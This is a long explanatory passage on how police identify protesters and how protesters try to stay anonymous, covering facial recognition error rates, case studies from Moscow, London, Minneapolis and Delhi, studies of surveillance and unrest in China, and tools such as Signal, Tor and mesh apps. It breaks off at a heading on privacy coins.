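Researchers disagree about whether poor images mainly cause facial recognition software to miss people or to match them to the wrong person. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, blurred, darkened and shrank computer-generated faces. The software missed many more people as the pictures got worse, while false matches were most common near the original quality. Grother found the reverse for tiny images, since different people can look alike at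 32 by 24 pixels. Cuellar and her colleagues searched only 167 stored faces with one open-source algorithm, so their result may not hold for a police database of millions.

Both studies found that errors were more common for some demographic groups than others. Cuellar and colleagues recorded the most errors for Black women. On one of Grother's charts, a threshold meant to give false matches in two of every 1,000 searches gave them in about one in 16 searches for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

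### Rare targets in a large crowd

Suppose a million people walk past live cameras that compare their faces with a watchlist, and 100 of them are on it. If the software flags 90 percent of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, it gives 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,900). About 8 percent of its alerts (90 / 1,090) are correct. Officers who stopped everyone it flagged would stop about eleven people who are not on the list for each person who is.

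Precision improves quickly as the false match rate falls. The table keeps detections at 90 of the 100, although in practice the software would miss a few more at a stricter threshold.

| False matches per face scanned | False alerts | Correct alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 3 | 90 | 96% |

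London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and reported 10 false alerts, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the same deployments led to 962 arrests. South East Londoner found that false alerts fell from 87.5 percent of the force's alerts in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. These figures come from the police's own records and don't count wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert.

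Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black. Ten cases are too few to measure a bias, but the pattern fits NIST's results. After one false alert, officers held the community worker Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents.

The length of the watchlist also matters, because the software compares every face with every entry. Suppose the list in the first example had 10,000 names, and the police cut it to the 1,000 people most likely to attend, 60 of whom do. At the same threshold, false alerts fall from 1,000 to 100 and correct alerts from 90 to 54, so precision rises from 8 to 35 percent. A short list of known organisers is therefore much easier to use at a march than a long list of all wanted people.

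### Searching recordings of a protest

When police want to name everyone at a protest, nearly every face belongs to somebody they are looking for, so they do not have the rare-target problem. They can use retrospective facial recognition, which matches faces later from recorded images. Suppose they film 10,000 marchers and search a passport database that includes all of them. Because of blur and hats, the software gives the right name for only 60 percent of the marchers, a wrong name for 2 percent and no name for the rest. That is 6,000 right names and 200 wrong ones, a precision of 97 percent, even though this software gives twenty times as many false matches per face as the software in the first example.

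Police working from recordings can also pick the sharpest frame of each person from hours of video, including video that protesters post themselves. If officers only want the people who broke windows, they can find them in the footage first and search for those faces alone. French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters in October 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

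The 200 people wrongly named would have to show that they had been somewhere else. In Michigan and New Jersey, police arrested Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks after software matched them to pictures of other men. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, has counted at least seven confirmed misidentifications in the United States, according to Cuellar and colleagues. Six of the people accused were Black.

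### Moscow's metro cameras

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist then facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) describes what followed. The metro police's anti-extremism unit found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. None contained his name, but the unit had his name and home address within two days. Officers arrested him at a metro station a week after the protest, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to give notice of a demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

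The police reports document the Telegram pictures and the metro recordings. Glukhin also alleged that software had matched his face to a name and that live cameras had then located him for the arrest. He said the officers had told him about the cameras. He could not prove his allegations because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition, but the government did not deny them when the Court asked. By September 2020 all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had live facial recognition, but the system was still fairly new when the police arrested Glukhin.

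In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition and found that they had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. Russia had by then left the European human rights system, so the judgment did little for Muscovites. It also did not forbid the practice elsewhere. Cocito (2024) reads it as allowing the police to identify protesters this way if detailed rules and safeguards are in place.

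According to a report quoted in the judgment, Russian police identify people at ordinary demonstrations by comparing footage with photographs from passports, transport cards and social networks, and sometimes charge them more than six months later. Courts have up to a year to deal with the most common protest offence. Someone who got home from a march without being arrested could therefore spend months not knowing whether they would be charged.

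### A London march

The Met first used live facial recognition at a protest on 16 May 2026, when about 60,000 people joined Unite the Kingdom, an anti-immigration march led by the activist known as Tommy Robinson. South Wales Police had already used it at a demonstration outside a Cardiff arms fair in 2018. Jaffer reports in *Met Police boss explains decision to not use facial recognition* that the Met chose not to use the cameras at Robinson's 2025 rally, weeks after using them at the Notting Hill Carnival, and had to deny applying double standards.

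Officers put the cameras at Euston and King's Cross stations, where marchers were likely to arrive, according to Sylhet Mirror's *Forty-three arrests after enormous £4.5m police operation keeps rival protests apart* (2026). There were none on the route. The Met told Reuters it had intelligence about a possible threat from someone attending. The alerts led to three arrests, all of people wanted for missing court dates and none linked to either protest, according to Vibe 107.6's *Police share breakdown of 43 arrests made during two rival London protests*.

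The Met says it destroys the facial template of anyone who does not match. If so, marchers who were not on the watchlist remained as anonymous as before. In *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026), the campaign group Big Brother Watch still warns of "a nation of suspects". It objects that people had to pass an identity check on their way to a lawful march, and someone with an unpaid fine or an immigration problem may not trust the police to ignore them.

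The cameras are spreading to places where marches often go. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Met plans fixed cameras in the West End and Soho, and Crow's Nest lists permanent ones on Oxford Street from December. According to Big Brother Watch (2026), 100 officers are now trying out handheld devices that can scan a person's face on the spot.

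### Observers and protesters in Minneapolis

American immigration agents have used facial recognition on people observing or protesting against them. On 10 January 2026 Nicole Cleland, a volunteer with a group that observes ICE, the deportation agency, was driving behind an agent in Minnesota when he stopped and walked over. He addressed her by name, although they had never met, and told her he had facial recognition. Three days later she learned that she had lost membership of two schemes for faster airport checks. Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations* describes her case and the lawsuit she has joined.

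Photographs and videos show agents at protests scanning faces with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent agency, calls the app lawful. In September 2025 the department signed a $3.75 million contract with Clearview AI, which has collected more than 50 billion images from the internet. The contract covers investigations of attacks on officers. In one case, the FBI used facial recognition on stills from protest videos posted online, and the resulting name appeared in a criminal complaint about damaged property.

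Other claims are less certain. Local activists say agents told at least seven citizens that they were being recorded with the technology. One agent told a protester that she was now in a "domestic terrorism" database, but his remark does not establish that one exists. Nobody has explained why Cleland lost her travel privileges, and the agent could have got her name from her number plate. Agents' remarks may deter people even if they are bluffs, because protesters cannot check them.

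### Student protests in Delhi

In June and July 2026, tens of thousands of Indian students gathered at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in Delhi, after officials cancelled the results of the national medical entrance test because exam papers had leaked. Inzamam and Kar (2026) reported from the protests in *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*. They saw drones overhead, photographers working for the police, and a van named Ikshana with eight cameras that matched the faces of passers-by to police databases.

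The evidence about how police used the matches is thinner. William Tharien, a 19-year-old who went regularly, said he saw officers detain students at a metro station after recognising them from footage, partly by their bags and the style of their masks. This is one person's account, but if he was right, masks did not help much, because officers could still pick students out by the rest of their outfits.

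### Phones and number plates

Protesters who cover their faces can still be located through their phones. Phone companies need to know which mast each phone is near in order to deliver calls, and many app makers record and sell more precise locations. On 21 January 2014, during protests in Kyiv, people near the clashes received a text message telling them they had been registered as participants in a mass disturbance. The phone companies denied sending it. Someone using a device that imitates a mast can send such a message to every phone nearby without knowing the owners' names.

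Investigators can then identify the phones' owners by requesting account details. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the FBI obtained from Google a list of more than 5,000 devices that had been in or near the building, then asked for the account details of about 1,500. Google has since moved most users' location histories onto their own phones, but data brokers offer another source of location data. Biometric Update reports that Homeland Security spent nearly $10 million on tools that collect social media posts and brokers' data. Some of these tools can also locate phones.

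Phone records locate people less precisely than photographs do. A mast in a city centre may serve several streets, so a list of nearby phones includes those of residents, waiters and bus passengers. Comparing the lists from several marches removes most of these bystanders.

Number plate readers photograph passing cars, convert the plates into text and store the text with the time and place. A plate leads to the registered owner, who may not have been driving. In 2005 officers in London stopped John Catt, an 80-year-old peace campaigner, after a reader detected his van's number plate. Police had put a marker on the van because it had been seen near demonstrations at an arms factory in Brighton.

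Many American towns rent licence-plate readers from Flock, which lets police search one another's records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation reported in November 2025 that more than 50 agencies had searched the network in connection with protests. Crow's Nest lists a 2026 report that an intelligence-sharing centre in Orange County had told police to watch people who opposed the Flock cameras.

### Masks and mask bans

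Governments restricted masks long before surveillance cameras existed. In the 1840s, tenant farmers in New York's Hudson Valley refused to pay rent to large landowners. They put on calico gowns and sheepskin masks and drove off the officers who came to collect. In January 1845, the state made it a crime to appear in public in disguise. That August, disguised men shot and killed an undersheriff at a farm sale.

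Alabama banned masks in 1949 because Ku Klux Klan hoods let local men terrorise their neighbours without being recognised. In 1956 the state demanded the names of the NAACP's members. Anonymity had protected the attackers in the first case and their likely victims in the second, so a rule that always allowed or always forbade it would have harmed people in one case or the other.

Later bans mostly targeted demonstrations. West Germany prohibited face coverings at them in 1985. In 2019 France set a penalty of up to a year in prison for hiding one's face at a protest where there is disorder. Hong Kong banned masks at protests in October 2019, and thousands of people marched in masks the next day. The city's top court upheld the ban in December 2020, when the government was requiring everyone to wear a mask in public because of Covid-19.

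New York repealed its 1845 anti-mask law during the pandemic. Nassau County banned masks in 2024 after pro-Palestinian protests, with exceptions for health and religion. British police can order people in a designated area to uncover their faces. On 16 May they arrested a woman at London's pro-Palestinian march after she appeared to refuse, according to LADbible.

Facial recognition makes both masks and mask bans more useful. NIST found in 2020 that a surgical mask raised the failure rate of the best algorithms from about 0.3 to 5 percent when they checked whether two photographs showed the same person. Most mask wearers can therefore still be identified if the camera gets a clear view. A full face covering works better, especially when many people wear one, because the only masked person in a crowd is easy to follow until she takes the mask off.

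American immigration agents have worn masks during raids, and their department says that people who identify officers threaten them and their families. The NAACP kept its members' names from the state of Alabama for much the same reason. But unlike NAACP members, immigration agents can arrest people, and someone they mistreat may need an agent's name to complain.

### Reasons for identifying people

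The Met says its live cameras have helped officers arrest about 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the work, told Reuters about a convicted paedophile who is back in prison after the cameras picked him out walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that police will fail if they cannot match criminals' use of technology. Chiswick also cites quarterly surveys in which about 80 percent of Londoners support the cameras, though people who support them in a shopping street may not support them at a march.

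Police also say they use facial recognition at protests because a crowd can frighten others out of public life. Before the May march, a senior officer said that Jewish and Muslim Londoners had felt intimidated by earlier protests and that some had avoided the city centre or hidden signs of their faith (Police Professional, *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time*). Fraser Sampson, Britain's former biometrics commissioner, considers how masks and AI surveillance affect who can be held responsible in *Masking protest* (2026).

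These reasons support looking for particular suspects, which a watchlist can do without naming anyone else. They give much less support to identifying a whole crowd, but the same cameras can be used for both. If London's police kept the footage and searched it against passport photographs instead of photographs of 17,000 wanted people, they could name most of the marchers who had walked past with their faces uncovered.

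## Whether protest falls when protesters can be identified

Big Brother Watch predicted that live facial recognition at London's Unite the Kingdom march in May 2026 would discourage many people from speaking out. The march was about half the size of the same movement's rally in September 2025, which police put at 110,000 people or more. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed the police to ban Budapest's Pride march, use facial recognition to identify people who came anyway, and fine them up to 200,000 forints (about €500). But at least 100,000 people marched on 28 June, far more than in any earlier year, and the police later announced that they would not pursue them.

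The London movement may have lost momentum, and the Hungarian ban itself brought many people out. To learn how identification affects protest, researchers need to compare places or people that are similar except in how easily the state can identify protesters.

### AI and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tried to do this for China. Their record of unrest consists of 9,267 Chinese events from 2014 to 2020, taken from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. The events are classed as protests, demands or threats, such as a threat to boycott, and only about a quarter are protests.

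A search of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from firms that work on facial recognition. The search covered 7,837 such firms. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

Police bought more AI after unrest in their prefecture, an administrative area usually made up of a city and its surroundings. When unrest was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much a quantity varies), they bought 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the recruits worked at desks.

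This makes a simple comparison misleading, because AI ends up where unrest is common. The researchers needed something that causes unrest but that the police do not control, and they chose the weather. Their method had four steps:

1. Find the days on which people were protesting somewhere else in China, since local people are then more likely to be ready to protest too.
2. Let software choose, from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, those that best predict whether unrest also broke out locally. Combinations involving thunder, visibility and rainfall had the most weight.
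3. Add up the predictions for each prefecture and quarter, which gives the unrest that the weather would lead one to expect.
4. Compare how much unrest actually followed in prefectures whose police had already bought a lot of AI and in those whose police had bought little.

Suppose two cities have the same run of weather that favours protest, and only one has equipped its police with AI. If unrest rises less in that city, the technology may be the reason. Let W be how favourable the weather is and A how much AI the police have, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The baseline estimate is then

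extra unrest due to weather = (0.92 − 0.23 × A) × W.

In a prefecture with an average amount of AI, unrest rises by 0.92 standard deviations when the weather is one standard deviation more favourable to protest than usual. With one standard deviation more AI, it rises by 0.69, a quarter less. When the researchers measured AI and cameras bought together, the figures were 0.91 and 0.34, a drop of more than half. Cameras without AI did not detectably change how much unrest rose.

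Firms that won police contracts after local unrest produced about 49 percent more software over two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became more likely to export. Police spending on repression may therefore fund better tools for it, some of which other governments can buy.

### Weaknesses of the estimate

The baseline result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large slightly more than 5 percent of the time, and economists normally require less than 5 percent. Within the usual margin of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about half. The result is statistically significant when the researchers adjust for population or for all their local economic measures, and the result for AI and cameras together is significant in every version.

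The reduction also applies only to the extra unrest that the weather brings. In a quarter with average weather, prefectures with one standard deviation more AI had about 0.15 fewer events, compared with an average of 2.4, and this gap almost disappeared with all the adjustments. The technology seems to have reduced surges of unrest but had little effect on its everyday level. The number of events had a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few places may also drive the result.

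Relying on news reports is another weakness, because Chinese censors influence what gets reported. If police can identify people who film protests, the number of reports may fall even if the number of protests doesn't. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, that counts from Radio Free Asia were very similar, and that their result holds separately for protests, demands and threats.

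Censorship has since become a bigger problem for anyone counting protests. *China Dissent Monitor 2025*, by Freedom House, an American group that campaigns for democracy, lists 5,343 events for 2025, 44 percent more than in 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, Freedom House counted only 846, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier, but it thinks tougher censorship explains much of the drop. The changes in these counts are therefore weak evidence of whether surveillance deters protest.

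Even if unrest fell, the design cannot show that lost anonymity was the reason. AI may help police arrive sooner, arrest more criminals or settle disputes before they grow. Beraja and colleagues ruled out some alternatives. Neither past unrest nor AI bought by other government bodies, such as hospitals and schools, significantly weakened the effect of weather, and adjusting for police hiring hardly changed the estimate. These checks suggest that police technology mattered but not how it worked. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja describes the technology as "effective in chilling unrest", which implies that people were afraid, but his data cannot show this.

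The researchers are more cautious in the article itself, claiming only that AI contributes to the state's power to coerce, not that it is the main reason for China's political stability.

### Removing organisers before a protest

A state can reduce protest without frightening the public if it stops the few people who organise it. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, examines whether cameras in China scare people away from protesting and whether they help the state stop organisers. The researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with 136,330 protests.

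Cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres in the most heavily watched places, and some protests seem to have moved a block or two away. Cities with more cameras did not have reliably fewer protests, but cities whose governments had bought facial recognition did, especially where cameras were dense. The researchers conclude that visible cameras mostly move protests, whereas identification lets the police reach organisers before a protest grows. Like *AI-tocracy*, the paper links purchases to counts of events, and cities that buy facial recognition may differ in other ways that affect protest.

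Arrest records support the idea that protest falls when protesters can be identified. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) studied 660 Chinese counties and districts that the government chose to pilot street surveillance systems, completed in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Pilot counties then each arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties, nearly double the other counties' average of 0.13. Across all the pilots, that is about 66 extra arrests a year. Most of the prisoners in his data were held for activities that organisers need, such as speech, association or spreading information. Xu relied on lists compiled by human rights groups, which miss some prisoners, but arrests in the two groups of counties had followed almost the same path before the last wave of systems.

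An earlier phase of the same programme linked population databases with identity checks at hotels and stations. Counties with completed systems spent less on welfare and roughly 4 to 12 percent more on public security. Xu argues that a government that cannot tell its fiercest opponents from the merely dissatisfied has to buy off everyone, and that it can spend less on this once it knows whom to arrest. People who would never protest may therefore lose benefits too.

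China also relies on large numbers of grid workers to keep order, each of whom watches over a group of households and mediates quarrels. Some cities track these workers through phones that report their location, and require them to upload photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, examined 51,611 contracts for surveillance equipment and found that protests fell in cities that used this tracking, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). Zhang found that the tracking reduces protest on its own, even though it does not identify protesters.

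Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, also found that cameras and human agents both reduced the number of protests, but only a greater presence of agents made complaints less likely to escalate into unrest. Agents in many neighbourhoods start each month with ten points and lose between two and five if they fail to settle complaints and prevent collective action. They reassure some residents and threaten others, so this effect mixes intimidation with help.

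Surveillance might also reduce protest by making people more content. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that crime fell faster in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, and that people there felt safer and were more satisfied with the government. Crediting the whole fall in unrest to lost anonymity would overlook the possibility that some people had less to protest about, as well as the work of the grid workers.

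### Willingness to take part

An experiment can separate the effect of identification from that of policing more cleanly. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) reports one from March 2019, in which 539 students at two Chinese universities filled in paper questionnaires. They read about students who were considering an online complaint to the education ministry because their university had moved them from a new dormitory to a run-down one without a refund. All participants read that taking part in the complaint could bring punishment. Some then read that the university was monitoring students digitally, some that it was using student informers, and some that it did not know who was taking part, so that those who complained could expect to stay anonymous.

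Digital monitoring lowered students' willingness to join by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 4, where the average was 2.3. It had a larger effect on how many others they expected to join. On average, students thought 43.7 percent of their dormitory would take part, and digital monitoring cut that by 15.8 percentage points. Xu's analysis suggests that students held back mainly because they expected fewer others to join, as the threshold models predict. This explanation is less certain, because students who expected a high turnout might have been keener to protest for other reasons.

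Informers lowered trust in fellow students by 1.4 points out of 10, compared with 0.6 for digital monitoring. Informers also lowered approval of the university, while digital monitoring had no clear effect on it. This supports the earlier comparison with the Stasi's informers, and it may explain why governments can expand digital surveillance with so little resistance.

These students answered questions about an imaginary online complaint. Xu argues that if surveillance deters students from a fairly safe protest, it should deter people from dangerous ones even more. The opposite is also plausible, since someone willing to face riot police may care less about a camera. An experiment on facial recognition at street marches would be more informative, but it would still measure people's intentions, not whether they turn up.

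### Campaigns since 2010

Movements have been winning less often, though the decline began before most police forces could use AI. According to Nonviolence International's *From Social Media to the Frontline*, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that more than 40 percent of nonviolent revolutionary campaigns succeeded from the 1960s to about 2010, but fewer than 34 percent have since then. Violent campaigns have done even worse. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, a page about Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, gives a much higher rate of defeat, about 90 percent of mass movements for democracy since 2010. The two figures presumably cover different sets of movements.

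Chenoweth blames much of the decline on a worldwide drift towards authoritarian rule and on governments that have learned to withstand mass protest. They may use surveillance to do so, but they also use censorship and propaganda. The older data are also disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the best-known comparison of peaceful and violent campaigns, by Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They found misreported results and concluded that the data do not establish a large advantage for peaceful campaigns. Their criticism does not address the decline over time, but it is a reason for caution about conclusions drawn from a few hundred very different campaigns.

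Surveillance could also make movements fail without making them smaller. Many campaigns succeed when soldiers, police or officials stop obeying orders. *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021), published by the congressionally founded USIP, identifies the loss of such defections as one of two main challenges that digital technology poses to protesters. Zhang's grid workers show how this could happen, because a worker whose phone reports his route can no longer quietly skip a patrol.

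### Movements that grew anyway

Some people protest even though they believe the state is watching them. In *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), researchers interviewed Ugandans who oppose an oil pipeline, and every interviewee assumed they were under extensive surveillance. One had changed phones three times after hearing strange noises on the line. Such noises are poor evidence of a tap, but this person believed they were being watched and protested anyway. The interviews don't include people who had already stopped protesting out of fear.

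On 16 June 2019, people in Hong Kong marched against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. The police estimated the crowd at 338,000, while the organisers estimated nearly two million. To avoid being identified, protesters covered their faces, paid cash for metro tickets and later pulled down lamp posts that they suspected of scanning faces. Their turnout therefore shows how willing people are to protest while they still have ways to hide. Police went on to arrest more than 10,000 people and prosecute nearly 3,000. The government withdrew the bill, but the marches stopped in 2020, when the city limited gatherings because of Covid-19 and Beijing imposed a national security law. Identification made the arrests easier, but the new law and the pandemic would probably have ended the marches without it.

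Protests spread across Iran in September 2022 after Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old whom the morality police had detained over her headscarf, died in custody. They lasted for months, although the state already had photographs of its citizens in its identity card system. Human rights groups counted more than 500 deaths and about 20,000 arrests, and the authorities executed several protesters. In April 2023, after the protests had died down, the police announced that they would use cameras to identify women without headscarves and send them warnings. Many women still went out bareheaded. Loucaides, in *An end to privacy*, uses Iran as one of three cases to argue that facial recognition is ending protesters' safety in numbers. If so, the effect was incomplete, because huge crowds came out again in January 2026. Security forces killed thousands of people, which suggests that the state could not rely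 on identification to keep them at home.

On 8 September 2025, young people in Nepal marched against corruption and a ban on 26 social media platforms, and police killed 19 of them. The prime minister resigned the next day, and within days participants had used the chat service Discord to help choose an interim successor. Their accounts and videos left plenty of records, but the government fell before it could use them. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026), in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, point out that movements like this one often have no leaders, which helps them spread but makes bargaining harder. The lack of leaders should also make them harder to stop by arresting organisers in advance.

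**The United States, 2025 and 2026.** Protest grew while the government's ability to identify protesters was also growing. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a university project, found significantly more protests in the first five months of President Trump's second term than in the same months of his first, according to *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors* (Aboulafia, 2025). *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*, by David Karpa, reports that immigration agents had acquired software that lets them draw a circle around a protest on a map and see where the phones in it go afterwards.

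Few people who marched in the largest American demonstrations faced any consequences. The government focused on people it could punish without a criminal trial. In 2025 it detained several foreign students and graduates over pro-Palestinian activism, and an official testified that analysts had reviewed about 5,000 names, many from a website that publishes activists' profiles. A federal judge ruled that September that the policy violated the right to free speech. Protesters also had some success. In February 2026, after weeks of protests in which agents killed two citizens, the administration announced the end of its large immigration operation in Minnesota. Attendance among foreign students could easily fall without a noticeable change in the total number of protests.

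### Size, timing and regime type

None of these studies measures how many people identification keeps at home. In Xu's experiment, willingness fell by about an eighth, and the estimates in *AI-tocracy* range from no effect to offsetting about half of a surge in unrest. Losses of that size would not have saved Hong Kong's extradition bill, since half of the police's own count for 16 June is still 169,000 people. But they could easily end a protest by forty workers over unpaid wages, because the police can visit all forty. Most unrest in China is local, so the Chinese estimates may apply better to local protests than to revolutions.

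Before a protest, identification seems to work mainly against organisers, and the evidence that it deters ordinary people is weaker. After a protest, it determines who is punished for going, but that punishment can only discourage later protests, and only among people who hear about it. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid-19 lockdowns and censorship. Police traced some of them through their phones and detained them over the following weeks, but by then the government had dropped most of the restrictions. The protests may not have been the main reason, as the virus was already spreading out of control. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites this movement as evidence that surveillance makes organising harder but cannot remove grievances such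 as unpaid wages or demolished homes.

What happens to protesters once officials have their names depends on the kind of government. The marchers in Budapest faced a €500 fine that the police never imposed, while Iranians risked execution. Brookings' *How technology is altering citizen protests* (2025) finds no clear winner yet in the United States but warns that the authorities often prevail in countries that turn illiberal, such as Hungary, Turkey and Poland. However, surveillance did not stop Polish voters from removing their government in 2023. Cebul, in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, still considers the United States a favourable place for mass protest despite growing obstacles.

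Democracies may not reject tools that identify protesters. In Karpa's 2022 survey of 1,000 Americans, about 41 percent approved of a government system that could identify people who had joined an unauthorised protest. Approval was 33 percent among people under 30 and highest, at 51 percent, among those over 60, the group least likely to march.

Carrozza and colleagues think the greatest danger lies in countries between democracy and dictatorship. China spent decades building neighbourhood committees and recruiting informants before it added AI, and a weaker state can now buy part of that capacity ready-made. But facial recognition reduced protest most where China already had dense cameras, and a state still needs officers to visit organisers at home. A government that buys the cameras without having the officers may identify many protesters but be able to do little about them.

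## Ways of keeping anonymity, and how they fail

In 2019, protesters in Hong Kong covered their faces and paid cash for metro tickets. Someone organising a protest today can also use software that hides her messages, browsing or payments. Some countries also limit by law what officials may collect about her. How well each protection works depends on who is looking for her and how many other people use it.

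### Encrypted messages

Apps with end-to-end encryption scramble a message on the sender's phone and unscramble it on the recipient's, so the company that carries it cannot read it. In 2016 an American grand jury demanded records about a user of Signal, an app that stores very little about its users. Signal could supply only the dates the person opened the account and last connected.

WhatsApp encrypts messages in the same way but can reveal more about who is in touch with whom. According to an FBI guide from January 2021, obtained by the transparency group Property of the People, the company could tell investigators every 15 minutes whom a suspect was messaging. If the treasurer of the nurses' strike fund messaged 60 colleagues the night before a walkout, the police could not read what she wrote, but they could find out whom she had contacted and visit them. Signal does not keep a record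 of whom its users message, but it requires a phone number to sign up, and that number may be registered in the user's name.

Encryption also cannot protect a group from its own members. In March 2025 senior American officials accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group where they were discussing air strikes on Yemen. In January 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, announced an investigation into Signal groups that Minneapolis residents used to track immigration agents, after a right-wing activist said he had infiltrated the groups.

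### Tor

The Tor browser hides which websites a person visits by sending her traffic through three computers run by volunteers. The first receives her internet address but not the website's, and the last receives the website's address but not hers. Her internet provider can see only that she is using Tor, and connecting through a disguised entry point can hide that too.

Someone who can watch both ends of a Tor connection can match the timing of the traffic. If a burst of data leaves a user's house at 21:04:10 and a burst of the same size reaches a forum a moment later, and this happens repeatedly, that user is almost certainly the forum's visitor. German police used timing analysis in an investigation of Boystown, a large child abuse site. They worked out which entry computer a suspect was using, and a court then ordered a phone company to identify customers who connected to it. This took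 a lot of work against one important target, so most Tor users are still hard to identify in practice.

### Mesh apps

A government can stop both Signal and Tor by shutting down the internet. Mesh apps get around a shutdown by passing messages directly between nearby phones over Bluetooth. One of them, Bitchat, which the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey launched in July 2025, needs no account or phone number. Nepalis downloaded it nearly 50,000 times on 8 September 2025, the day of the march against the social media ban, and Ugandans turned to it when their government cut off the internet around the January 2026 election.

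A Bitchat message can make up to seven hops of about 30 metres each, so it can travel roughly 200 metres, enough to cross a square but not a city. These apps have also had serious security flaws. Bridgefy was popular with Hong Kong's protesters, but in 2020 Martin Albrecht and colleagues found that an attacker could track its users, read their messages and crash the whole network with a single message. Soon after Bitchat's release, a security researcher showed that one user could impersonate another.

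Sending files directly between phones may also leave records that identify the sender. Protesters in China used Apple's AirDrop to send leaflets to strangers' phones on the metro. In January 2024 Beijing's justice bureau announced that a forensic institute had recovered senders' phone numbers and email addresses from the logs on a recipient's phone, and that police had identified several suspects.

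### Rewriting by AI

An AI model can identify a writer from a single text, but it can also disguise the writer. In 2023, Saiteja Utpala, Sara Hooker and Pin-Yu Chen had ChatGPT paraphrase film reviews, then tested software that identifies authors by their writing. Paraphrasing lowered the software's score, which combined precision and recall, by 46 percent when it had been trained only on the original reviews and by 26 percent when it had also been trained on paraphrased ones. The paraphrases kept the reviewers' opinions, since software could tell favourable reviews from hostile ones as well as before.

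These attackers were much weaker than current models, so the disguise may well be less effective now. It also hides only the writing style, so a good paraphrase of the nurse's complaint about her hospital would keep clues such as her night shifts and her move from Leeds. Changing the facts would protect her better but might make the complaint useless.

A columnist who wants to publish an unsigned pamphlet probably gains something from having an AI model rewrite it, because so many people now write with AI that a bland, polished text points to nobody in particular. But unless she uses a model on her own computer, the company that runs it receives her original text.

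### Conspicuous users

On 16 December 2013 Harvard University received emailed bomb threats just before final exams. The sender, a student named Eldo Kim, had used Tor and a disposable email address. Investigators did not need to break Tor, because they could check who had used it on the university's wireless network in the hours before. Kim confessed when they questioned him.

His anonymity set was the handful of people using Tor on campus that morning. Dissenters' anonymity also depends on how many other people use the same tool. Suppose a city of a million adults has 2,000 protest organisers, who all use the same encrypted app. If only 1,000 other people use it, two in three users are organisers, and the police can question everyone who has it. If 400,000 others use it for everyday messages, only about one user in 200 is an organiser, even though the encryption is the same.

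Turkey treated use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, as evidence of guilt. The government blamed the failed coup of July 2016 on followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, who it said had used the app, and identified about 100,000 people as ByLock users. Courts convicted many people of belonging to a terrorist organisation largely on that basis. In December 2017 prosecutors acknowledged that more than 11,000 of those accused had never meant to use ByLock and that other apps had redirected their phones to its server. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey for convicting a teacher in this way.

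A popular app that encrypts everyone's messages by default protects dissenters better than a specialist one, even if it keeps more records, because using it doesn't make them stand out. Governments can weaken this protection by blocking the app. Russia moved to block WhatsApp completely in February 2026 while promoting Max, a state-backed messenger. Russians who reach WhatsApp through software that gets around the block now stand out more than they did when nearly everyone used it.

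### Privacy coins and mixers
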